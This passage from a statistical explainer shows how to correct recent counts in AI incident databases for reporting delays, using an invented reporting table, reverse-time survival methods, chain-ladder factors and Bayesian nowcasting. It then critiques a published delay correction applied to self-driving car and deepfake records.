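Once the dates are settled, the analyst sorts the incidents into a reporting table with one row for each month of occurrence and one column for each month of delay. A delay of 0 means the incident entered the database in the month it happened, and a delay of 1 means it entered the following month. In this invented example, the analyst has a snapshot of the database from the end of April, and no report takes longer than three months.

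| Month of incident | Delay 0 | Delay 1 | Delay 2 | Delay 3 | Recorded by end of April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| February | 48 | 24 | 12 | | 84 |
| March | 56 | 28 | | | 84 |
| April | 64 | | | | 64 |

The empty cells are for reports that will arrive in May, June and July, so they don't mean zero. Each diagonal from lower left to upper right shows the incidents added in one calendar month. In April, for example, the database added 64 + 28 + 12 + 10 = 114 incidents.

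The snapshot should fall at the end of a month. If the analyst took it on 15 April, the latest diagonal would cover only half a month. The simplest solution would be to leave out everything entered in April.

Incidents appear to level off and then fall by about a quarter in the last column, but they rise by 60% in the "Delay 0" column, where all four months are counted at the same age.

### Working backwards from the longest delay

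Reports of January's incidents have had three months to arrive late, while reports of April's have had none. The calculation therefore works through the delays one at a time, starting with the longest, and for each delay uses only the months old enough for reports that late to have arrived.

Only January is old enough to show a delay of three months. Of its 80 incidents, 10 were reported after three months, a share of 10/80 = 0.125. The other 87.5% were reported within two months, so $F(2)$ = 0.875.

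*Delay 2.* January and February are both old enough. They have 10 + 12 = 22 incidents with a delay of exactly two months. The comparison group is every incident from those months with a delay of two months or less, which is 70 from January and 84 from February, or 154. January's ten slowest incidents don't count here, because February's equivalents haven't arrived yet. The share is 22/154, or one in seven. Six sevenths of the incidents that arrive within two months must therefore arrive within one:

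$$F(1) = 0.875 \times \tfrac{6}{7} = 0.75$$

*Delay 1.* January, February and March have 20 + 24 + 28 = 72 incidents with a delay of exactly one month, out of 60 + 72 + 84 = 216 with a delay of one month or less. The share is one third, which leaves two thirds for delay 0:

$$F(0) = 0.75 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.5$$

So half of all incidents enter the database in the month they happen. In general, let $n_d$ be the number of incidents with a delay of exactly $d$, and $R_d$ the number with a delay of at most $d$ among months that are at least $d$ months old. Then

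$$q_d = \frac{n_d}{R_d}, \qquad F(d) = \prod_{j=d+1}^{m}(1-q_j)$$

This calculation is very close to Kaplan–Meier but runs backwards. It starts with January's 80 incidents at delay 3. Ten of them drop out, leaving 70, and February's 84 join, making 154. Then 22 drop out and March's 84 join, making 216. Incidents from recent months join late because they have had too little time to show a long delay. Kaplan–Meier allows for late entry, so it can be used here once the analyst reverses the direction of time.

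Statisticians developed this approach during the AIDS epidemic. *Nonparametric Analysis of Truncated Survival-Data, with Application to AIDS* (Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola, 1988) studies how long AIDS took to develop in people infected through blood transfusions. The data included only people who had already developed AIDS, so nobody knew how many had been infected this way. The paper deals with this truncation by considering the process in reverse time. *Regression Models for Right Truncated Data with Applications to AIDS Incubation Times* (Kalbfleisch and Lawless, 1991) also covers reporting lags.

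The calculation combines January's incidents with March's, so it assumes that both have the same pattern of delays, at least over the range of delays the table can show. Statisticians call this assumption quasi-independence, and it often fails for AI incidents.

### Why pooling all the delays goes wrong

The correct $F(0)$ is 0.5. Skipping the steps above and taking the share of all incidents in the snapshot that have a delay of 0 gives 208/312, or 0.67, which is too high.

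| Delay $d$ | $F(d)$ from pooling | $F(d)$ working backwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

Most of the error comes from April. All 64 of its incidents have a delay of 0 because no longer delay could have been observed by the end of April. They contain no information about how fast reports arrive, but pooling treats them as 64 examples of fast reporting. The backwards calculation does not use them.

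The error is larger when the number of incidents is growing, because more of the sample then comes from recent months, for which only short delays can be observed. The scenarios in the table below all have the same delays and start with 80 incidents in January, so they differ only in trend.

| Trend in incidents, January to April | Pooled $F(0)$ | True $F(0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every month | 0.56 | 0.5 |
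| Constant | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| As in the reporting table | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Doubling every month | 0.77 | 0.5 |

If the number of incidents is constant, the error shrinks as the database gets older, because the recent months become a small part of the whole. Under steady growth it never goes away. If incidents multiply by $g$ every year, the number of recorded incidents with a delay of $d$ years is proportional to

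$$f(d)\,g^{-d}$$

where $f(d)$ is the true share of incidents with that delay. The AI Index counts rose by about 55% a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, pooling gives a one-year delay only 65% of its proper weight relative to an immediate entry, and a two-year delay only 42%. An analyst who pools will therefore correct too little, and the shortfall will be largest when incidents are growing fastest.

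### The insurers' version

Insurers get the same answer from a method called the chain ladder, which works forwards. They first convert each row of the table to running totals.

| Month of incident | By delay 0 | By delay 1 | By delay 2 | By delay 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| February | 48 | 72 | 84 | |
| March | 56 | 84 | | |
| April | 64 | | | |

They then calculate how much the totals grow from one column to the next, using only the rows that have both figures:

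- from delay 0 to delay 1: (60 + 72 + 84) / (40 + 48 + 56) = 216/144 = 1.5
- from delay 1 to delay 2: (70 + 84) / (60 + 72) = 154/132 = 1.167
- from delay 2 to delay 3: 80/70 = 1.143

A month's first count therefore grows by a factor of 1.5 × 1.167 × 1.143 = 2 before it is complete. The first count includes half of the month's incidents, which again gives $F(0) = 0.5$. The last two factors multiply to 1.333, so $F(1) = 1/1.333 = 0.75$.

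The two methods agree because they use the same numbers. In the backwards calculation, 72 of 216 incidents took exactly one month to be reported, so the other 144 were reported sooner. The chain-ladder factor is therefore 216/144, which equals $1/(1-72/216)$. Each factor equals $1/(1-q_d)$ in the same way.

The chain ladder is convenient for AI incidents because it needs only the number of incidents per month of occurrence in each snapshot, not the date each incident was entered. Suppose the earliest surviving snapshot is from the end of February and shows 60 incidents for January and 48 for February. It doesn't show how many of January's 60 had been entered by the end of January, so the analyst can't use January to estimate the first factor. That factor can still be estimated from February and March, as (72 + 84) / (48 + 56) = 1.5, and the other two don't change.

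A disadvantage of using raw totals is that they also change when editors merge records or correct dates. If an editor moves an incident from March to January, January's total goes up as if a late report had come in. Tracking each incident by its ID number prevents this.

### Comparing types of incident

With enough data, an analyst could make a separate table for each type of incident, such as crashes or voice-cloning scams, but many cells would then have two or fewer incidents.

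*The Analysis of Delays in Disease Reporting* (1990) offered a way round this for AIDS cases, using logistic regression, a standard method for modelling yes-or-no outcomes. Each step of the backwards calculation is such an outcome: among incidents with a delay of at most $d$, was the delay exactly $d$? The data for the regression are then 10 out of 80, 22 out of 154 and 72 out of 216, divided by type of incident. In the simplest model,

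$$\log\frac{q_d}{1-q_d} = \alpha_d + \beta x$$

where $x$ is 1 for scams and 0 for crashes. There is one $\alpha$ for each delay and a single $\beta$ for the difference between the types, so scams and crashes share most of the information. A positive $\beta$ means that scams are slower, since a larger share of them arrive at the late end of whatever range is visible.

### Fitting a smooth curve

In a monthly table, a delay of one day counts the same as one of 25 days, and the estimates vary widely when the counts are small. The alternative is to assume the delays follow a standard curve with one or two adjustable parameters and find the values that fit best. Abraham and colleagues used a log-normal curve.

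The fit has to allow for truncation. Suppose an incident happened $t$ months before the snapshot. It can be in the data only if its delay was $t$ or less, so the probability of seeing a delay of $d$ is not $f(d)$ but $f(d)/F(t)$. Multiplying these over all incidents gives the likelihood, which the best-fitting curve makes as large as possible:

$$L = \prod_i \frac{f(d_i)}{F(t_i)}$$

For an April incident in the table, $d$ and $t$ are both 0, and $f(0)/F(0)$ is 1 for every curve, so April again has no influence on the result. Without the division by $F(t_i)$, the analyst would be fitting a curve to the pooled delays and would repeat the pooling error.

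Sun, Qin and Huang note that methods for truncated data usually condition on the truncation time in this way. Here, that means taking each incident's date as given and estimating only how long its report took. The number of incidents in each month then does not enter the calculation, so growth no longer causes a bias.

The table method is a special case of this likelihood, with no assumption about the shape of the curve. Each term breaks up into the steps of the backwards calculation:

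$$\frac{f(d)}{F(t)} = q_d \prod_{j=d+1}^{t}(1-q_j)$$

The probability that a January incident has a delay of one month is the probability that its report did not take three months (7/8), times the probability that it did not take two given that it did not take three (6/7), times the probability that it took one given that it took neither two nor three (1/3). The product is 0.25, which matches the 20 out of 80 in the table. The maximum-likelihood values of $q_d$ are the observed shares, 10/80, 22/154 and 72/216.

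A smooth curve can be very sensitive when the delays are long compared with the time available. The exponential curve, $F(d) = 1 - e^{-d/\mu}$, has the mean delay $\mu$ as its only parameter. If every incident in the data happened six months before the snapshot, and the average delay among the recorded ones is $\bar d$, the best-fitting $\mu$ solves

$$\bar d = \mu - \frac{6}{e^{6/\mu}-1}$$

The last term is the amount by which truncation shortens the average.

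| Average delay in the data | Estimated true mean, $\mu$ | Estimated share recorded within six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.8 months | 88% |
| 2.5 months | 5.9 months | 64% |
| 3 months | no finite estimate | – |

In a small sample, the observed average delay could easily be half a month higher by chance, which would more than double the estimated mean. At an average of three months, the delays look evenly spread over the six months, and a long mean delay fits the data about as well as an extremely long one. Including older incidents makes the estimate much more stable because they have had more time to be recorded.

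### Reports slower than the longest delay

The example assumed that no report takes longer than three months, but nothing in the table supports that. Suppose another 20 of January's incidents will be reported between May and the end of the year, and the other months have the same proportion of late reports. January will then end up with 100 incidents, of which 40 were reported in January, so the true $F(0)$ is 0.4. The table at the end of April would be identical, and the estimate would still be 0.5.

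The method estimates $F(d)/F(m)$, the share recorded within $d$ months among incidents recorded within $m$ months. Here $F(3)$ is 0.8, so the method gives 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. We can't estimate $F(3)$ itself from truncated data alone. Fitting a smooth curve gives a value, but that value comes from the curve's assumed shape, since two curves can fit the first three months equally well and differ greatly after that.

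The estimate is also least reliable near the limit, where the fewest months contribute. In the example, the share for delay 3 depends entirely on January, and $F(d)$ for every shorter delay is calculated from that share. If 20 of January's incidents had taken three months instead of 10, the share would be 20/90, and $F(0)$ would fall from 0.5 to 0.44 even with no change in the other months. By the end of December, nine months of incidents would be old enough to contribute to that share, so an unusual January would matter far less.

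## Correcting recent counts and stating the uncertainty

To correct a recent month, divide its recorded count by its reported fraction. If the snapshot holds $C$ incidents from a month that is $d$ months old, the estimated final count is

$$\hat N = \frac{C}{F(d)}$$

Epidemiologists call an estimate like this a nowcast. The table below shows nowcasts for the invented database as of the end of April, first with the correct fractions and then with those from pooling all the delays.

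| Month of incident | Recorded | $F(d)$ | Corrected | Corrected with pooled fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 80 | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| February | 84 | 0.875 | 96 | 87 |
| March | 84 | 0.75 | 112 | 94 |
| April | 64 | 0.5 | 128 | 96 |

The raw count drops by about a quarter from March to April, while the corrected count rises by a seventh. Correcting with the pooled fractions also gives a rise from March to April, but one so small that a reader could easily conclude that growth had stopped. It also shows growth of 20% since January, when the real figure is 60%.

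The analyst can use the same fractions to estimate when the missing incidents will arrive. A quarter of all incidents enter the database one month late, an eighth two months late and an eighth three months late, so April's other 64 should come in as 32, 16 and 16. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) fills in the empty cells of a reporting table in this way. The forecast for May is 58 late entries: 32 from April, 14 from March and 12 from February. If 20 or 120 arrive instead, the analyst will know within a month that something is wrong.

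Real databases can need corrections this large. For *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026), Razakason, Racek and colleagues saved weekly copies of ACLED, a database of armed conflict and protest. The copy from the end of June 2024 listed 445 events in Africa for one week of that month. By December, the count for that week had risen to 870, so the June count was only 51% of the December count.

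### How far off the estimate for April could be

An estimate of 128 should come with a prediction interval, a range that should contain the final count 95% of the time. Its width depends on chance, errors in $F$, and incidents that arrive in clusters.

**Chance.** Suppose for now that $F(0)$ is exactly 0.5 and that incidents happen independently of each other, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The analyst expects 64 more April incidents because 64 have arrived so far. This forecast can go wrong in two ways. The 64 already recorded may be an unusually high or low number for a month like April, which contributes a variance of 64. The number still to come will also vary around its own average, which contributes another 64. The total is 128. For any count and fraction, the same reasoning gives

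$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat N - N) \approx \frac{C\,(1-F)}{F^2} = \frac{64 \times 0.5}{0.25} = 128$$

The standard deviation is the square root of 128, or about 11. Two standard deviations either side of the estimate gives a rough 95% range of 106 to 150. March has a narrower range, 100 to 124, because more of its reports have arrived.

This range is for the number of incidents the database will eventually hold. Judging whether the underlying risk has risen requires a wider range, because even a complete count varies by chance from month to month. The variance for that wider range is $C/F^2$, or 256, so the standard deviation is 16.

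**Errors in $F$.** The value of 0.5 is itself an estimate from a few hundred incidents. A bootstrap shows how much it could vary. The analyst takes January's 80 incidents, draws 80 from them at random with replacement, does the same for the other months, and recalculates $F(0)$ from the new table. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of the results shows the uncertainty. There is also a shortcut, which survival analysts know as Greenwood's formula:

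$$\operatorname{Var}(\log \hat F(d)) \approx \sum_{j=d+1}^{m}\frac{q_j}{(1-q_j)\,R_j}$$

For $F(0)$ this comes to 0.0052, which puts $F(0)$ between about 0.43 and 0.58. That uncertainty alone gives the April estimate a standard deviation of about 9. The estimate of $F(0)$ did not use April's count, so the two variances add to 128 + 85 = 213.

Errors in $F$ tend to push the corrected counts for all recent months in the same direction. In the earlier variation, where 20 of January's incidents rather than 10 arrive after three months, the corrected series would be 90, 108, 126 and 144. Every month is an eighth higher, but the growth is still 60%. Comparing the separate ranges for two months treats their errors as unrelated, so an analyst who cares about the trend should calculate the growth rate in each bootstrap repetition and report the range of those rates.

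**Clusters.** AI incidents don't always happen or get reported independently. One scam operation can produce a dozen incidents, and one newspaper investigation can bring several old ones to light in the same week. The counts then vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. The usual remedy is the negative binomial distribution, which has an extra parameter $\phi$:

$$\text{variance} = \mu + \frac{\mu^2}{\phi}$$

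Here $\mu$ is the mean. A small $\phi$ means strong clustering, and a very large one brings back the Poisson.

Abraham and colleagues found that the variance of monthly counts for self-driving cars in the AI Incident Database was only 1.2 times the mean. For deepfakes, the variance was 1.85 times what a Poisson model predicted, even after they allowed for the spread of deepfake tools, media attention and the trend over time. They also mention ratios of 12 to 14, apparently from counts by date of report, which can be that high because a single incident can generate dozens of articles. If the deepfake ratio applied to every cell of the invented table, April's total variance would be 1.85 times as large.

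| Uncertainty included | Standard deviation | Rough 95% range for April |
|---|---|---|
| Chance only | 11 | 106 to 150 |
| Chance and errors in $F$ | 15 | 99 to 157 |
| Chance, errors in $F$ and clusters | 20 | 89 to 167 |

Even the widest range for April lies above January's 80, but it includes March's 112. The analyst can therefore be fairly confident that April had more incidents than January, but not that it had more than March. A bootstrap that draws incidents one at a time misses the effect of clusters, so the bootstrap should draw whole clusters if the analyst can identify them.

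In large databases, chance matters much less than errors in $F$. *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* (McGough, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) tested nowcasts of flu-like illness in the United States, with about 14,000 cases a week, 82% of them reported in the same week. The formula for chance alone gives a range of less than 1% either way. An older method tested for comparison had a typical error of about 6%, and its 95% intervals were so narrow that none contained the true number in 170 weeks. Nowcasts of the OECD's monitor, which has hundreds of entries a month, could also have intervals that are too narrow.

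Johnson and colleagues estimate uncertainty from the errors in past nowcasts. They go back to earlier dates, make the nowcasts that were possible then, and compare them with the data that has arrived since. They then fit a negative binomial distribution to the errors, with a separate fit for each age of month at the time of the nowcast. The resulting interval reflects past errors from any source, without a separate calculation for each source. In all their case studies, on COVID-19 and norovirus, the corrected counts were closer to the truth than the raw ones.

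This method requires a long history. By default, their software uses a history three times as long as the longest delay, half of it to estimate the delays and half to measure the errors. If the longest delay were 12 months, the software would use three years of AI incidents.

### Zeros and very small fractions

If a month has no recorded incidents, dividing the count by $F$ gives an estimate of zero. The variance formula also gives zero, implying certainty that nothing happened. But if three incidents took place last month and each had a 0.2 chance of being recorded by now, the chance that none has been recorded is $0.8^3$, or 51%.

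This matters for narrow categories of incident. In the self-driving car data that Abraham and colleagues used, 57% of the 128 months had no incidents, and the average was 0.62 incidents a month.

One repair is to assume beforehand that every possible total is equally likely. The expected number of missing incidents is then

$$(C+1)\,\frac{1-F}{F}$$

For April this gives 65 instead of 64, which hardly matters. For a month with no recorded incidents and an $F$ of 0.2, it gives four. That would be far too high for a category that averages 0.62 incidents a month, and it comes entirely from assuming that large totals are as likely as small ones. It is much better to use the earlier months. If the rate is still 0.62, the expected number of missing incidents is 0.62 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

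Very small fractions cause the opposite problem. With an $F$ of 0.05, one extra submission in the last week of the month raises the estimate by 20 incidents. Small errors in $F$ also cause large errors in the estimate. Three recorded incidents give an estimate of 75 if $F$ is 0.04 and 50 if it is 0.06.

McGough and colleagues saw this in data on dengue, a mosquito-borne disease, in Puerto Rico. Laboratory tests take time, and only about 4% of cases were reported in the week the patient fell ill. In one week of August 1998, the number of these immediate reports rose by 16, while the average weekly change over the previous ten weeks had been 2.6. Dividing the 16 extra reports by 0.04 would give 400 extra cases, when the average was 48 cases a week. Their method is less crude than division, but it also badly overestimated that week's cases before correcting itself a week later.

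Some analysts cap the correction. Abraham and colleagues, for example, let the correction for deepfakes multiply the newest month's count by at most five. This cap prevents absurdly high estimates, but it makes the estimate too low on average when the true $F$ is below 0.2.

### Modelling the trend and the delays together

Division treats each month separately, whereas Bayesian nowcasting also uses data from earlier months. A Bayesian model starts with a prior, which is a rough probability distribution for each unknown quantity, and uses the data to narrow it down. The version by McGough and colleagues, NobBS, has three parts.

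The first is the trend. Let $\lambda_t$ be the expected number of incidents in month $t$ (their own data were weekly). The model assumes that each month resembles the one before:

$$\log \lambda_t \sim \text{Normal}(\log \lambda_{t-1},\ \sigma^2)$$

The model estimates $\sigma$ from the data. A value of 0.1 means the expected number typically changes by about 10% from one month to the next.

The second part of the model gives each delay $d$ a share $p_d$ of the incidents, and the shares add up to 1. The analyst can express prior knowledge about the shares as imaginary cases. In one example from the paper, the numbers 3, 30, 50, 10, 4 and 3 stand for 100 imaginary cases, of which 3 arrived at once, 30 after a week, 50 after two weeks and so on. McGough and colleagues used only ten imaginary cases in their own tests, so the real data soon outweighed them. Someone studying a new type of AI incident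 could base the imaginary cases on the delays of older types.

The third part connects the first two to the reporting table. If $n_{t,d}$ is the number of incidents from month $t$ with delay $d$, then

$$n_{t,d} \sim \text{Negative binomial}(\text{mean } \lambda_t\, p_d,\ \phi)$$

or a Poisson distribution with the same mean.

A computer then searches for combinations of $\lambda$, $p$, $\sigma$ and $\phi$ that fit all the filled cells at once, and keeps thousands of them, in proportion to how plausible they are. For each combination, it draws a random number for every empty cell and adds up the rows. *A modelling approach for correcting reporting delays in disease surveillance data* (Bastos, Economou and colleagues, 2019) describes this step for a similar model. This gives thousands of possible final counts for April, and the middle 95% of them form the prediction interval. The interval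 includes the effects of chance, clustering and uncertainty about the delays.

Insurers use models closely related to this one. *Negative binomial models for development triangles of counts* (2026) fits one to claim counts in a ten-row table, with a parameter for each row and each column. A table of monthly AI incidents could easily be that small.

The negative binomial is a safer default than the Poisson. New York City's health department ran NobBS on its COVID-19 data in 2020, and *Nowcasting for Real-Time COVID-19 Tracking in New York City* reports smaller errors and better intervals with the negative binomial. *Nowcasting to Monitor Real-Time Mpox Trends During the 2022 Outbreak* reports that the department used it again for mpox. For a series like the one for self-driving cars, with a ratio of 1.2, the choice will make little difference.

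**Telling the trend from the delays.** The newest month is the hardest to correct because it has only one filled cell. April's 64 reported incidents fit an expected number of 128 with half reported at once, or 107 with 60% reported at once, equally well. Choosing between these requires assuming that April's delays resemble those of earlier months and that April's total isn't too far from March's. If the editors worked faster in April, some of their extra speed will appear in the estimate as extra incidents.

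*Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* (Günther, Bender and colleagues, 2020) uses a model that allows reporting delays to change over time. The model describes the chance that a report arrives on a given day if it hasn't arrived before, and this chance can drift up or down, with a new direction every two weeks. In tests on simulated data with changing delays, the model's 95% intervals contained the true value 95% of the time, compared with 53% for a model that assumed constant delays.

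On the real Bavarian data, intervals from models with changing delays contained the true value less often, for example 82% of the time for one version and 90% for another. Günther and colleagues warn that a change in delay over the last few days remains particularly hard to distinguish from a change in the epidemic. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) presents a more flexible model, which estimates both the number of events and the chance of a report from what is known about each case and period, without a fixed formula for either. A database that adds about 50 incidents a month probably has too little data for that model.

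### What smoothing adds and what it can hide

Linking each month to the one before smooths the estimates, which helps most when the newest count is small or zero. In the Puerto Rico data, the older method that McGough and colleagues used for comparison produced no estimate for weeks without an immediate report, so it covered only 55% of the 989 weeks, while NobBS covered all of them. In the weeks where both gave an estimate, the typical relative error was 46% for NobBS and 124% for the older method. The 95% intervals from NobBS contained the true count in 85% of those weeks, so they were somewhat too narrow.

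A rough calculation shows how much smoothing changes an estimate. Take March's 112 as known. The smoothed estimate for April then lies between March's figure and the one from division. On a logarithmic scale, the weight on the division estimate is approximately

$$w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 1/C}$$

With a $\sigma$ of 0.1 and 64 recorded incidents, $w$ is 0.39, and the estimate for April is 118 instead of 128. With fewer recorded incidents, $w$ shrinks and the estimate moves towards March's.

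Now suppose a company fixed a dangerous product at the end of March and the true number for April is 64, with 32 recorded so far. Division gives 64, but the smoothed estimate is 98 because, with so few reports, the model puts three quarters of the weight on March. The estimate wouldn't show the full effect of the fix until another month or two of reports had come in. It would also understate a sudden jump in incidents after the release of a new tool.

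Smoothing is also harder to justify for AI incidents than for infectious diseases. McGough and colleagues link successive weekly counts because one week's patients infect the next week's, but a chatbot's bad advice to one person doesn't cause bad advice to another. The number of AI incidents may still change gradually, since the number of people using AI usually does, but a single product update can change a system's behaviour for all its users overnight. Even for dengue, NobBS was least accurate in 1994, 2007 and 2010, when its predicted ranges rarely included the true number. All three years had many cases, so a good nowcast would have been most useful then.

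The analyst also has to decide how much history to include. *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* tried several lengths on the dengue data. With only the last five weeks, the estimate of $\sigma$ was unstable and the typical relative error exceeded 700%, but the error stayed between 60% and 66% with 12 weeks or more. *Bayesian imputation of COVID‐19 positive test counts for nowcasting under reporting lag* explains that a long history gives a reliable estimate of how fast the trend moves, while a short one adapts better to changes in reporting. Twelve weeks was enough for dengue because nearly all reports arrived within ten. Because its delays run to a year or more, an AI incident database needs several years of history, and its editors may well have changed how they work in that time.

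For most AI incident counts, I would expect the simple correction to be the sensible starting point.

The backwards calculation from the reporting table, limited to recent months, takes seconds, and anyone can check it. *Nowcast-It*, a toolbox for epidemic surveillance, uses essentially the same method as an alternative to Bayesian models. A Bayesian model is worth the extra work when the newest counts are small or often zero. Publishing the division estimate next to the smoothed one shows readers how much the smoothing changes the result.

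### Leaving out the recent months

The simplest way to deal with incomplete months is to leave them out. The software that Mengesha and colleagues wrote for comparing AI incidents over time has a three-month reporting buffer. It counts back three months from the day of the analysis and compares the last two complete months, quarters or years before that point. A quarterly comparison on 1 May would use October to December and July to September, so its newest incidents would be four months old.

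This works perfectly in the invented database because every report arrives within three months, but real delays are longer. In a quarterly comparison made on 1 April, the typical incident is about four and a half months old in the newer quarter and seven and a half in the older one. Interpolating between the points that Allmendinger and colleagues measured gives reported fractions of roughly 0.53 for the newer quarter and 0.62 for the older one. If both quarters had the same true number of incidents, the newer count would be about 14% lower.

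Comparisons of whole years have the same problem. On the same date, the typical incident from last year is nine months old, and the fraction reported so far is about 0.65, compared with at least 0.75 for the year before. A buffer removes the worst months, but it eliminates the bias only if it is at least as long as nearly all the delays. With a shorter buffer, the analyst should still divide the remaining counts by $F(d)$.

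An analyst with old snapshots can also compare periods at the same age, such as the October-to-December count on 1 April with the July-to-September count as it stood on 1 January. Reports for both periods have had the same time to arrive, so delay cancels out of the comparison without an estimate of $F$, provided that reporting speed has not changed.

Johnson and colleagues point out that a buffer also leaves less information about the latest trend, because it removes recent data. In the invented example, an analyst using a three-month buffer at the end of April would see no data after January and would miss a 60% rise.

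It is better to leave the last few months out when nobody needs to act on them, as in an annual report on a long-term trend, or when the database has too few incidents to estimate $F$ or no usable entry dates. It is also better when there is good reason to think that reporting has just changed, for example because the database has recruited new editors, since a nowcast would then be wrong and its stated uncertainty too small.

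The two approaches also work well together. Günther and colleagues published no estimates for the latest two days, for which they had very few reports, and nowcast the earlier days. An analyst of AI incidents could leave out any month with a reported fraction below about 0.2 and correct the rest. The threshold is a matter of judgement, but at 0.2, even a month with 50 recorded incidents has a corrected count that ranges from about 190 to 310 from chance alone.

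## A published test on autonomous vehicles and deepfakes

In April 2026, Abraham and colleagues applied a delay correction to two groups of records in the AI Incident Database (AIID), one on self-driving cars and one on deepfakes. For the cars, they could compare the results with the collision reports that California requires companies to file. The AIID series bore almost no resemblance to California's. The mismatch mostly reflects which crashes reach the news, so it is weak evidence about whether the delay correction works.

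Abraham and colleagues corrected for delay as one step towards placing each type of incident in one of six phases, as health agencies do with epidemics. The phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". After correcting for delay, they also tried to adjust for how much people use the technology and how much attention it gets. For deepfakes, they estimated use from the popularity of eight open-source tools and attention from Google searches.

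### How they corrected the counts

The authors measured the delay from incident date to report date and dropped negative delays and those over five years. They corrected counts only for months more recent than the 95th percentile of the remaining delays. For cars, they fitted a log-normal curve, which allows for many short delays and a few very long ones. It fitted better than two other standard curves. For deepfakes, they used the observed delays directly.

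| | Self-driving cars | Deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 75 | 296 |
| Reports | 565 | 1,114 |
| Period | July 2014 to February 2025 | March 2017 to September 2025 |
| Mean delay | 170 days | 17 days (after 2021) |
| Median delay | not given | 1 day (after 2021) |
| Months corrected | 6 | 4 |

This correction can't change the car series much. At an average of 0.62 incidents a month, six months should contain about four incidents, and the fitted curve implies that roughly one of them would still be missing.

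The authors describe a copy of AIID from 13 October 2025, more than seven months after the car series ends. If the car records come from that copy, every month in the series was more than six months old, so none needed correction under the authors' rule. The correction matters because they label the current phase for cars "rapid expansion" based on the newest month, February 2025, which has a corrected count of four.

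For deepfakes, 97.7% of incidents after 2021 had a report within four months. The authors allow the correction to multiply the newest month's count by up to five, which would turn a month with 13 deepfake incidents into one with 65. The delays they measured are too short to justify a factor that large. The median delay is one day, so at least half of all incidents have a report by the following day. Only incidents from the last day of a month have less time than that, so at least 48% of the month's incidents should have a report by the time it ends. The correction should therefore be at most about 2.1. Either the correction never reached the limit of five, or the software calculated something other than what the paper describes.

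### Delay figures that don't fit together

The car curve has two parameters. The natural logarithm of the delay in days has a mean of 2.84 and a standard deviation of 2.59. The paper doesn't work out what these imply, but the standard log-normal formulas give

$$\text{median} = e^{2.84} \approx 17 \text{ days}, \qquad \text{mean} = e^{2.84 + 2.59^2/2} \approx 490 \text{ days}$$

and, with $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution and 183 days for six months,

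$$P(D > 183) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln 183 - 2.84}{2.59}\right) \approx 0.18$$

A mean of 490 days is almost three times the 170 that the authors report. The five-year limit could explain part of the gap, because a log-normal curve with these parameters has a small share of extremely long delays that greatly raise the mean. The middle column below therefore applies the same limit to the curve.

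| | Curve, all delays | Curve, delays up to five years | Reported in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 490 days | 110 days | 170 days |
| Share longer than six months | 18% | 15% | about 5% |
| 95th percentile | 3.3 years | 20 months | six months |

The limit brings the mean below 170 days, so the reported mean is at least in a plausible range. The six-month window is still too short, because covering 95% of delays on the fitted curve would take a 20-month window, even without any delays over five years.

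The reported mean and the window are also hard to reconcile with each other. Suppose half the delays are 17 days or less, as on the curve, and 95% are six months or less. The largest possible mean is then

$$0.5 \times 17 + 0.45 \times 183 + 0.05 \times 1826 \approx 182 \text{ days}$$

That would require every delay to be as long as its group allows. A mean of 170 is almost as extreme, so the mean, the curve and the window probably don't all describe the same set of delays. Perhaps some figures use one delay per incident and others one per report. The paper doesn't make clear which it uses for cars, and with more than seven reports per incident, articles about later trials and investigations could lengthen the average considerably.

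The choice of window affects the corrected series. If the software uses the fitted curve, it multiplies the count for a month just inside the window by about 1.2. The month before that gets no correction, although the curve implies that nearly a fifth of its incidents are still missing. The corrected series would then jump at the edge of the window even if the number of incidents had not changed.

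### What the delays leave out

Abraham and colleagues recognise that data for recent months are incomplete, which they call right-censoring, but their procedure does not allow for right truncation when estimating the delays. They describe either fitting a curve to the observed delays or using those delays directly. Neither method, as described, divides each incident's probability by the chance of seeing it at all, as the truncated likelihood does.

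*Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (2022), an earlier study of hacking and data breaches, records each incident's delay and age, both of which such an adjustment needs. An incident's age is the time from the incident to the last reporting date in the data. The corrected counts for recent months rose, whereas the raw counts fell.

Truncation probably matters little for cars, because the series covers more than ten years and most of the incidents are old. Deepfake incidents are much more recent. The monthly averages in the paper imply that about 106 of the 296 happened in the last eight months, and about 53 in the last four. Those 53 could not show a delay longer than four months. Leaving them out lowers the share reported within four months from 97.7% to about 97%, so the error at that point on the curve is small.

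Truncation makes one of the authors' observations less convincing. They note that deepfake incidents from before 2019 often took several years to be reported, while those after 2021 typically took a day. An incident from 2024 could not have shown a delay of several years by October 2025, though reporting may well have become faster.

More seriously, these delays stop at the report date and leave out the wait until AIID added the incident. Atherton writes that the database processed some of the incidents added in August to October 2025 well after the first reports. The Atherton (2026) post on May to July 2026 describes editors working through older reporting and adding incidents in clusters, including a number involving autonomous vehicles. The Allmendinger team found a median of 117 days between the start of the harm and the listing date, which also suggests that a one-day median is far too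 short for this purpose.

Errors in the incident date can also distort the delays. One of the three most serious car incidents in the data is a San Francisco crash in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. The paper's list of severe incidents dates it to January 2023, but it happened on 2 October 2023, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). If the underlying data contain the same mistake, a crash that made the news quickly has a false delay of about nine months.

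### An untested assumption about severity

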